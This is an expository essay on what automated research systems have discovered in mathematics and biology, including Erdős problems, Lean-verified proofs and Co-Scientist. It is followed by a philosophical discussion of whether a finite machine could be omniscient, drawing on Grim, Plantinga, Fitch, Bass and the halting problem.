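Bisht and colleagues suggest teaching machines to choose problems by training them on public reviews of papers and research proposals. Reviews of proposals are especially interesting because reviewers write them before anyone knows the results. A model trained only to imitate those reviews would learn reviewers' preferences, including the mistaken ones. To learn which problems were worth choosing, it would also need records of how the projects turned out, which usually don't exist for rejected proposals.

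## What automated research systems have discovered so far

Mathematicians have listed hundreds of problems they want solved, so a machine working in their field doesn't have to choose its own. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed an unusually large number of them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected 1,217 of Erdős's problems on a website, and 652 were still unsolved in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

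The first big claim about AI and the Erdős problems was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Thomas Bloom's website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in papers he had missed, which was useful but created no knowledge. A proof checker would not have exposed the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

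In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof tested AI on ten research problems that experts had solved but not published. At least two had been open for years before the experts solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company thought at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the results were hard to check because the models made mistakes that no person who knew the terminology would make. The correct proofs were not new knowledge, since the experts already had the answers, but the model could not look them up.

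### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, then asked Bloom to pick the unsolved Erdős problems he considered most significant and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test made from the 68 problems he chose. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. It has no internet access but can use a computer algebra program and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

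Epoch AI tested five models, and only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Epoch AI then gave it more attempts with larger budgets, which raised its total to five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
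| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. Two examples are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 3, 5, 6 and 7, which has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

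No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Nearly all the money went to 172 attempts at problems the model never solved, and nobody knew in advance which problems it could solve.

Using Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, for example, has 180 such pairs. Erdős thought the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it grows faster than that. The proof was 18 pages long, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the original could cite. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have found the right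 idea for some problems but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem are too hard for the model.

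Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics papers came with Lean proofs. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on the same construction. It also corrected 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but the later Infobae article credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

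Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4 per cent, but that includes only errors found within a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Few people can judge the results quickly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Michael Douglas of Harvard University, however, thought the release marked a new era for mathematics. Both reactions are reasonable,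 since a proof can be correct and important even if it is badly written.

It is also unclear whether people chose all the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or had answers that contradicted what experts believed. They suggested the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, and it has not published the prompts, which might settle the matter. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem of science.

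### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite for every s greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values of s, including complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2.

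This matters because the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in the estimate is at most about x^θ, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. There are about 10⁴⁶ primes below 10⁴⁸, and the table shows roughly how large the error could be.

| Result | No zero has a real part above | Error for x = 10⁴⁸ |
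|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1/2 | 10²⁴ |
| OpenAI's stronger manuscript | 7/8 | 10⁴² |
| OpenAI's weaker manuscript | 11/12 | 10⁴⁴ |

Before October, nobody had proved any such limit below 1. Proving one establishes the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

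Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered some of the techniques the proof relied on. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Dunn said this one combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. In Boden's terms, the model combined ideas rather than transforming the field, but the result was still one of the most important in number theory in decades. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Dunn said in October he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it. People had edited the manuscript to make it easier to read, and OpenAI acknowledged that its work on the zeta function had departed from its standard procedure.

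On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to get through it. People who use and develop Lean therefore organised a check by machine, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes its four parts:

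1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

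The third part guards against a proof of something easier than the real hypothesis. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

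These checks make an error very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The listing is not a sign of doubt, because the institute's rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Mathematicians lack an explanation they can follow. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the outline Alpöge posted makes no sense to experts in the field, and that one of them said the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation to help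 other mathematicians. People know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. The proof still counts as knowledge in Popper's sense, like his unread tables of logarithms.

Alpöge had collaborated with Claude for months, and according to Quanta Magazine, the result seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. He wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. For example, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with the idea of using a chain of "theta lifts" (a technical construction) whose length is the square root of a quantity X in the argument. The Lean files establish that the theorem is true, but the evidence about who thought of what comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for Claude's maker.

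### Where the ideas came from

The same difficulty led to an open dispute in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved it can. The Next Web reports that the effort ran for 88 hours and used about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model working on parts of a task. Formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

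Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems, and they published their own results with Lean proofs. They alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute also affects what the case shows about machines. If OpenAI is right, the main ideas came from its model, but if Alpöge and Buckmaster are right, some of them came from people. Lean proofs cannot settle this, which would require examining the data the model had access to.

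Authorship doesn't reliably show who did what, even when there is no dispute. OpenAI signs its machine-generated results with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind lists its researchers. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI and authorship, points out that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it and could answer questions about it. These roles are now divided. For example, the model generated the arguments for ten results that OpenAI published in August, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for them, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

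Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged some use of AI, but only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Tests on cells and bacteria

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so the results there are more modest and less certain. The two best-known systems, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, both use groups of language-model agents. King describes Co-Scientist's agents as proposing, debating, ranking and improving hypotheses. *Quo Vadis?* notes that human experts supervise both systems.

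FutureHouse's researchers set Robin to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. They reported in 2025 that Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. Robin suggested drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. One of the drugs, ripasudil, already used in Japan for glaucoma, made the cells take up more waste. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug affects, and its analysis pointed to a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. The experiments support the hypothesis about the cells but do not show that the drug helps patients.

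Google's researchers tested Co-Scientist in a similar way. It proposed existing drugs for a form of leukaemia, experts chose which to test, and some slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that the DNA travels in shells that attach to the tails of various viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria the shell can enter. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first.

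The result is less striking than it looks, because the team had already published a paper in 2023 on how this DNA takes tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had that paper. According to the magazine New Scientist, the researchers had assumed at the time that the DNA could use only tails from viruses in the same cell. Co-Scientist had to drop that assumption, a short step that the researchers had not taken at first. They already had the answer by the time of the test, so Co-Scientist did not create new knowledge here, but it showed that it could have done so if someone had asked earlier.

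### Research on AI itself

The results of computing research by AI systems vary in how easy they are to check. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves programs much as the bin-packing search does. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and a method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve also made one component of the software for training Google's language models 23 per cent faster. Both results are easy to check, because anyone with the programs can count the multiplications or time the software.

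The AI Scientist, a more ambitious system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, goes from an idea through programming and analysis to a finished manuscript, according to King. In 2025 its makers picked three of its papers from a larger number and, with the organisers' permission, submitted them to a conference workshop. Reviewers gave one of them high enough marks for acceptance. The makers withdrew it, as they had agreed, and said that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments in a paper, so their marks are much weaker evidence of new knowledge than a timing test.

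### Who did which part

The table compares the main cases by the stages of research. In every row, a machine proposed at least part of the answer.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Terms and tools | What checked the result | Who interpreted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Epoch AI's test | Erdős and Bloom | Existing mathematics, in Lean statements that people or programs wrote | A proof checker | Mathematicians, who have only begun |
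| October manuscripts | OpenAI, and possibly the model | Existing mathematics | A proof checker for about 42 per cent of the main results, people for others | Mathematicians, in the few fields they have reached |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann and Alpöge | Existing mathematics and Mathlib, with unexplained new ideas | Several proof checkers | Alpöge and Rubinstein, so far in outline or draft |
| Robin | FutureHouse's researchers | Published biology and standard cell tests | Experiments that people carried out | Robin analysed the data, and people judged its medical value |
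| Co-Scientist | Biologists | Published biology | Experiments, or a result the biologists already had | Biologists |
| AlphaEvolve | Google DeepMind's researchers | Programs and a scoring rule that people supplied | Automatic scoring | Google DeepMind's researchers |
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a theme that people chose | Existing machine-learning software | Human reviewers | The system wrote the paper, and people judged its worth |

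### How far the verifier explains the record

The most important results come from mathematics, the field with the strictest verifier, as one would expect from the *NOVA* model. A company can let a model attempt thousands of proofs and use a proof checker to keep only the correct ones, whereas a biologist cannot test thousands of drugs on patients.

A strict verifier, such as a proof checker, can reject bad ideas with very little computation, but the model still has to come up with a good one. In Epoch AI's main test, every problem had an equally reliable checker, and the best model still failed on 66 of the 68.

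A proof checker is not always necessary. Experts were able to examine the quasi-Riemann proof by reading it because it combined ideas they already knew. Alpöge's proof needed a checker because no person could read the whole argument.

The speed of verification also affects which discoveries people have heard about. The Lean community confirmed Alpöge's proof in a day. Biologists would need years to find out whether an equally deep theory of ageing, proposed by a machine the same day, was right. Mathematics' lead over biology in this record therefore overstates the difference in what machines can do in the two fields, although nobody knows by how much.

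Writing about OpenAI's August results, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to judge whether the answer matters, even with a perfect proof checker.

### Which of the sceptics' claims survive

These cases show that a computer can return more than what people already know. Nobody knew that the conjecture in the first Erdős problem was false until GPT-6 Astra disproved it under controlled conditions, without internet access. The disproof was new even though it follows from the axioms of mathematics, as does every theorem that people have proved.

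Some of the October results and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture contradict what experts believed. This also undermines Felin and Holweg's view that a language model sides with the majority of its training texts. In mathematics, at least, a model can reach an unpopular conclusion by argument. Felin and Holweg could reply that a proof settles the matter at once, whereas the Wright brothers had to act on a belief before they could test it.

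Wolf's description of language models as gap-fillers fits the quasi-Riemann proof fairly well, since every idea in the proof was already known. But his low opinion of gap-filling doesn't fit, because some gaps are so hard that the best mathematicians had failed to fill them for more than a century.

The argument from Popper and Deutsch is harder to judge. A proof that experts can follow shows both that a theorem holds and why, so the quasi-Riemann proof looks like a small but real piece of explanatory knowledge. That counts against their conclusion, at least in mathematics. But Deutsch was mainly thinking of theories about the physical world, and none of the biology results comes close to a new theory. Robin and Co-Scientist proposed familiar kinds of mechanism, such as a drug acting on a gene or a virus tail attaching to a shell. The proof also doesn't contradict the claims Bisht and colleagues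 make about autonomous research in the natural sciences, because they excluded mathematics from the start.

Machines have made the least progress on Battleday and Gershman's hard problem. In nearly every case, people chose the question, and they had usually stated it in its final form long before the machine began. The possible exceptions are the odd questions in the October release, about which OpenAI has said nothing, and the new ideas that the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find in Alpöge's proof. If one of those ideas is a new concept that Claude introduced, it would be the strongest evidence yet that a machine can change the concepts a field uses, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell.

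## What omniscience would mean for a finite system

A machine that solved every problem on Bloom's list would still not know all of mathematics, because mathematicians can always pose another problem. Asking whether a physical system could know everything first requires deciding what "everything" includes.

"Instantiated omniscience" is not an established term in philosophy or computer science, and its origin is unclear. Its most useful meaning is complete knowledge of a stated domain, realised in a physical system. *ASI as the New God* (2024) uses a similar phrase, "constructed omniscience", for the access to information that an artificial superintelligence might have, including the whole internet and private data from household appliances. But access to data is much less than knowledge. For example, the hospital ward's records could not show whether bad sleep causes headaches.

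A finite system can easily be omniscient about a small domain, but larger domains are harder. Noughts and crosses, for example, has 5,478 possible positions, and a computer that stores the result of perfect play from each one knows everything about who can force a win.

Philosophers have mostly discussed omniscience as an attribute of God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Omniscience*, the standard definition is that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Such a being also knows which propositions are false. If "the Moon is made of cheese" is false, then "it is false that the Moon is made of cheese" is true, so the being knows it. The definition does not require the being to be incapable of error, so a machine could satisfy it today and stop satisfying it tomorrow because of a memory fault.

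### Stored and on-demand knowledge

A system has stored knowledge of the truths it holds explicitly, and on-demand knowledge of the truths it could produce if someone asked and gave it time. New World Encyclopedia's *Omniscience* draws a similar distinction between total omniscience, actually knowing everything that can be known, and inherent omniscience, being able to know any such thing one chooses to. Thomas Aquinas thought that God sees all things together and does not work anything out, but the philosopher George Mavrodes conjectured that God infers everything he knows.

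No finite machine can store every truth. For each whole number n, it is true that n + 1 is greater than n, which gives infinitely many separate truths. A memory of a trillion bits that used 50 bits for each truth would be full after 20 billion of them. Any larger finite memory would hold more but would also fill up.

A short program does much better by accepting any number n and printing the sentence "n + 1 is greater than n" with the number filled in. It stores one rule and produces the instances on demand, so an infinite number of truths does not by itself rule out on-demand omniscience. A real computer would still fail for numbers with more digits than its memory could hold.

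### Five versions of omniscience

The standard definition is the most demanding version of omniscience, and there are several weaker ones.

| What the machine would know | What it would need | What it might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Every truth | A way to represent truths of every kind | Nothing |
| Every truth that one language can express | A method that correctly sorts every sentence of the language into true or false | Truths that require a new concept |
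| Every consequence of what it already knows | Unlimited time and memory for reasoning | Whether it is raining |
| Every fact about the physical world | Instruments that miss nothing, and room for the results | Whether an unsolved conjecture in mathematics is true |
| The best answer available within a budget | The best program for the questions it will face | Anything too expensive to find out |

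**Every truth in one language.** A sentence is a finite string of symbols, so a program can list all the sentences of a language, starting with the shortest. But no program can sort the sentences of arithmetic into true and false, because some questions are undecidable. Even a perfect sorting would leave out some truths. Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, argues that a language for describing numbers cannot express every property of numbers. The reason is easiest to see if we number all the language's predicates, which are phrases such as "is even".

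| Number | Predicate with that number | Does the predicate apply to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | is even | No |
| 2 | is prime | Yes |
| 3 | is less than 10 | Yes |
| 4 | is odd | No |

Now consider the property a number has when the predicate with that number does *not* apply to it. The numbers 1 and 4 have this property, while 2 and 3 lack it. It differs from "is even" for the number 1 and from "is prime" for the number 2. It differs from every predicate on the list for at least one number, so the language has no predicate for it. A richer language could have one, but the same construction would produce a property that the richer language cannot express. In practice, a missing concept, such as oxygen in STAHL's phlogiston chemistry, is a more serious limit.

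Knowing **every consequence** of what one knows is called logical omniscience. A logically omniscient being that knew only the rules of chess would know nothing about the weather except truths of logic such as "either it is raining or it is not". Aaronson remarks that no mortal being has come anywhere near logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task for logicians as finding a balance between an ideal reasoner and a real one, such as a person with limited attention or a computer with limited time and memory.

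A finite region of the world may contain only finitely many physical facts, but a machine would have to know them all as well as store them. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) points out that one formal definition of knowledge can be applied to a rock on the Moon. The rock's temperature depends on whether it is in sunlight, so by that definition the rock "knows" whether it is in sunlight. By the same standard, the universe would trivially know every physical fact about itself. A better standard is that the system can use its record to answer questions, which the rock cannot do.

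Philosophers also disagree about whether physical facts include the future. Peter Geach held that there is no future to know apart from present trends and tendencies. Others think God knows only how probable different futures are. On either view, a machine could know every physical fact without knowing what anyone will freely choose to do next year.

Omniscience could mean giving the best possible answers within fixed limits on time and memory. For any single question, some trivial program gives the right answer, so "best" has to refer to a range of questions. It might mean the highest average score on all questions of up to 1,000 characters, with one second for each. Only finitely many programs fit into a finite memory, so at least one must have the highest score. A finite machine can therefore be omniscient in this sense in principle, although finding the best program might take far more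 computation than running it.

But this version requires very little. If a system has one second to factor a 600-digit number, the best available answer may be "I don't know". A pocket calculator could in principle be omniscient in this sense if its budget were small enough. What a machine knows then depends mostly on its budget, as it did in Epoch AI's test, where GPT-6 Astra solved more problems with extra attempts and larger budgets.

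Some current predictions about all-knowing machines meet none of these standards. In *Measuring Science in Bits, Watts and Lifetimes* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes summarises a paper by Jad Nohra, which argues that one person could know all of science until about 1750. Nohra claims that a single AI already commands the whole of mathematics, and expects the same for the rest of science around 2030. The claim about mathematics makes sense only if "the whole of mathematics" means what mathematicians have already written down. An AI with that knowledge would be a remarkable scholar, but most of the 68 Erdős problems would still be open.

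### Whether there is such a thing as all the truths

Grim also has a more direct argument against knowing every truth, based on a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor. A set of three truths, a, b and c, has eight subsets: the empty one, three with one member, three with two, and the full set. For each subset there is a truth about whether a belongs to it. That makes eight truths, and the original set has room for only three of them. The general argument has five steps:

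1. Suppose that some set T contains every truth.
2. For each subset of T, there is a separate truth about whether some chosen truth, such as "2 + 2 = 4", belongs to that subset.
3. There are therefore at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members, even if it is infinite.
5. There are therefore more truths than T contains, so T does not contain every truth.

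Cantor's theorem uses the same trick as the numbered predicates. If each member of T is paired with a subset of T, the members that do not belong to their own subsets form another subset, which is not paired with any member. Grim concludes that there is no set of all truths. An omniscient being's knowledge would be such a set, so on this view no omniscient being can exist, and knowledge has no maximum.

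The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993), a published exchange of letters. He accepted that there is no set of all truths but questioned whether omniscience requires one. A parallel argument shows that there is no set of all propositions, yet it makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or not true. Likewise, a being could know every truth even if truths do not form a set.

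Grim answered that logicians use sets to explain words like "every". He also restated his argument without sets. If some property belonged to all truths and to nothing else, then by Cantor's reasoning, more properties would apply to one or more of those truths than there are truths. Each such property gives rise to a further truth, so the original property would not belong to all truths after all.

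Plantinga rejected this version's premise that, for any pairing of truths with properties, there is a further property of being a truth to which its paired property does not apply. Not every description picks out a property. For example, "the property of not applying to itself" doesn't, because such a property would apply to itself only if it didn't. Grim objected that mathematicians need such constructions for some of their most important results, and that Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which ones to reject. Plantinga replied that when premises lead to a contradiction, he gives up the one with the least intuitive support.

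Plantinga also argued that Grim's position defeats itself. If no proposition can be about all propositions, then that claim cannot be a proposition, because it is about all propositions. Grim had suggested putting phrases such as "all propositions" in quotation marks, so that he would mention the idea without using it. Plantinga asked what the conclusion was without the quotation marks. Lembke (2012) agrees that the argument is self-defeating. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, replies instead that "truth" is not a proper sortal, which is roughly a term for things one can count, like "sheep". If so, the lack of a set of all truths does not imply that the whole truth is incomplete.

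Plantinga seems right that the lack of a set of all truths is not enough to refute omniscience, but his reply requires him to give up a premise that looks innocent, as he admits. The dispute makes little difference for a finite machine. If T is infinite, the truths in the second step outnumber the sentences of any language, so a machine that has to put what it knows into sentences could not know most of them, even if an infinite mind could know them all.

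The argument does not apply to some smaller domains. Grim notes that it works only where truths about sets of truths in the domain also belong to the domain, as they may in metamathematics, the study of mathematical systems themselves. Such truths do not belong to the domain of noughts and crosses, because whether a set of truths about the game contains a particular truth has no bearing on who can force a win.

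### Truths that nobody can know

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that some truths are unknowable unless someone, at some time, knows each truth there is. On 1 May 1200, a certain oak tree had either an even or an odd number of leaves. Suppose the number was even and nobody ever finds out. The following sentence is then true:

"The number of leaves was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even."

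Fitch's argument shows that nobody can know this sentence:

1. Suppose that someone knows the whole sentence.
2. She then knows each half of it, so she knows that the number was even.
3. People can know only what is true, so the second half is true, and nobody ever knows that the number was even.
4. She therefore both knows and does not know that the number was even, which is impossible.

Someone could have counted the leaves, but then the second half of the sentence would have been false. The same construction works for any truth that nobody ever knows.

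This does not rule out an omniscient being, because if one exists there are no unknown truths to build such a sentence from. It is a bigger problem for a machine with on-demand knowledge. Suppose the machine could work out the number of leaves on the oak, but nobody ever asks and it never does. The sentence about the oak is then a truth the machine could not have come to know, so the machine could not know every truth.

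But this limit is minor. If someone asked the machine about the sentence, it would work out the number of leaves and correctly answer that the sentence was false, because the machine now knew the number. A machine could therefore correctly answer every question people ask even though it could not come to know every truth. The problem also disappears if the sentence specifies a time. At one o'clock, the machine could know that the number was even and that nobody had known this before noon.

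### Whether a being could know that nothing is missing

Robert Bass of Coastal Carolina University argues that an omniscient being could not know that it was omniscient. Its omniscience would then be a truth it did not know, so it would not be omniscient. He imagines a supposedly omniscient person called Todd, and "hiders", beings that can perfectly conceal their existence from everyone else.

If a hider is in hiding, Todd is missing a fact. If there are none and Todd believes this, he is correct. But if hiders are possible, he is right only by luck, because everything would look exactly the same to him if there were one. Like the people who saw the mirage, he lacks knowledge. Bass concludes that Todd has to know that hiders are *impossible*.

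It is hard to see how Todd could rule out hiders, since the idea of a hider contains no obvious contradiction. The existence of a being from which nothing can hide would rule them out, but Todd could not be sure he was such a being without first ruling out hiders. Bass considers whether God would do better, since God could reason that he created everything and created no hiders. But according to traditional belief God himself is uncreated, so he cannot assume that nothing else is.

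Suppose, finally, that someone proves that an omniscient being exists, and therefore that hiders do not exist. Todd could follow the proof and still not know that *he* was that being. Bass calls this the identification problem. Even if Todd had never made a mistake, that would not solve the problem, because he might never have met the questions he would get wrong.

An obvious objection is that knowledge does not usually require ruling out every possibility of error. Bass allows that a woman called Susan can know it is raining, even though she can't rule out that a film studio's special-effects team is deceiving her. He replies that Susan has evidence of rain, while nothing Todd observes could be evidence about a perfect hider. That may be too strict, because Todd might have excellent evidence for a theory of the world that rules out hiders, and so know indirectly that there are none. Bass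 also concedes that he has not shown hiders to be possible in the broadest sense, and he does not claim that his premises are necessary truths.

The argument is more convincing as a warning about physical science than as a proof about God. Bass mentions beings that only some observers can detect, such as ones that Martians would notice but humans would not. A particle that affected none of a machine's instruments would be hidden from the machine in the same way. The machine could perfectly explain every measurement it had made and still not know whether its list of particles was complete. Noughts and crosses doesn't have this problem, because the rules generate every position and a program can check that none is missing.

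### What a list of facts may leave out

The standard definition of omniscience covers only knowledge that something is the case. In 1966 the philosopher Norman Kretzmann argued that each person also has knowledge that no one else can have. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is in hospital with amnesia. He knows that he himself is in hospital, but he doesn't know that Jones is, because he has forgotten his name. If he were confused in a different way, he could read in a newspaper that Jones was in hospital without realising that he himself was there.

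A computer can be in the same position. Suppose two identical servers each hold the same complete description of their data centre, including the fact that server 12 is overheating. Neither can tell from the description which server it is, so server 12 cannot tell that it should shut itself down.

One reply is that "I am in hospital" is true from some perspectives and false from others, where a perspective consists of a person and a time. The philosopher Edward Wierenga uses this idea to revise the definition of omniscience. An omniscient being must know what is true from each perspective, but it needs first-person knowledge only from its own. Under this definition, God can know that "I am in hospital" is true for Jones without believing that he himself is in hospital.

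A machine could easily meet the first-person part of this definition. Server 12 needs only a label with its own number and a working clock. It needs the clock because "it is now noon" is true for only a moment, so no fixed archive, however large, can contain the knowledge of what time it is. To stay omniscient, the machine would have to keep updating that knowledge.

Experiences are a harder case. Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, calls a being omnisubjective if it has a perfect first-person grasp of all subjective states. Such a being would know what coffee tastes like to each person who drinks it. Linda Zagzebski, who introduced the idea, thinks omniscience requires it. There may be a conflict here, since Bass mentions the question of whether God could know what it is like to have a limited perspective without having one. A machine without experiences might know every fact about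 the chemistry of coffee and the brains of coffee drinkers and still not know what coffee tastes like to them. It is disputed whether it would then be missing a further fact.

Know-how raises a similar question. Aaronson's examples are riding a bike and swinging a golf club. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly to the left, which makes the bike lean into the turn. Many good cyclists don't know this, and someone who has only read about it will still fall off. Some philosophers reply that know-how is itself knowledge of facts, because the cyclist knows that a particular way of moving is a way to stay upright.

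The gap between facts and skills is smaller for a machine. A complete list of facts would include the text of a program that can keep a bicycle upright, and the fact that it works. A person who read the program would still have to practise for days, but a robot with suitable motors and sensors could run it.

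## Truths that no program can compute or prove

A machine with on-demand knowledge doesn't have to store every truth, as long as it can answer any question people ask. Some questions will be vague, and others will need an experiment. But even if people asked only about arithmetic and computer programs, where every question has a definite answer, no machine could answer them all.

### The halting problem

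Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that divides 1591 by each prime in turn until one fits will stop at 37. A program that counts upwards from 1, with no instruction to stop, never will. It can be hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops when it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

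The halting problem is to write one program that decides, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Essentially following an argument of Turing's from 1936, one can show that nobody could write it:

1. Suppose that someone has written such a program, H, and that it always answers correctly.
2. She uses H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input.
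3. D uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops.
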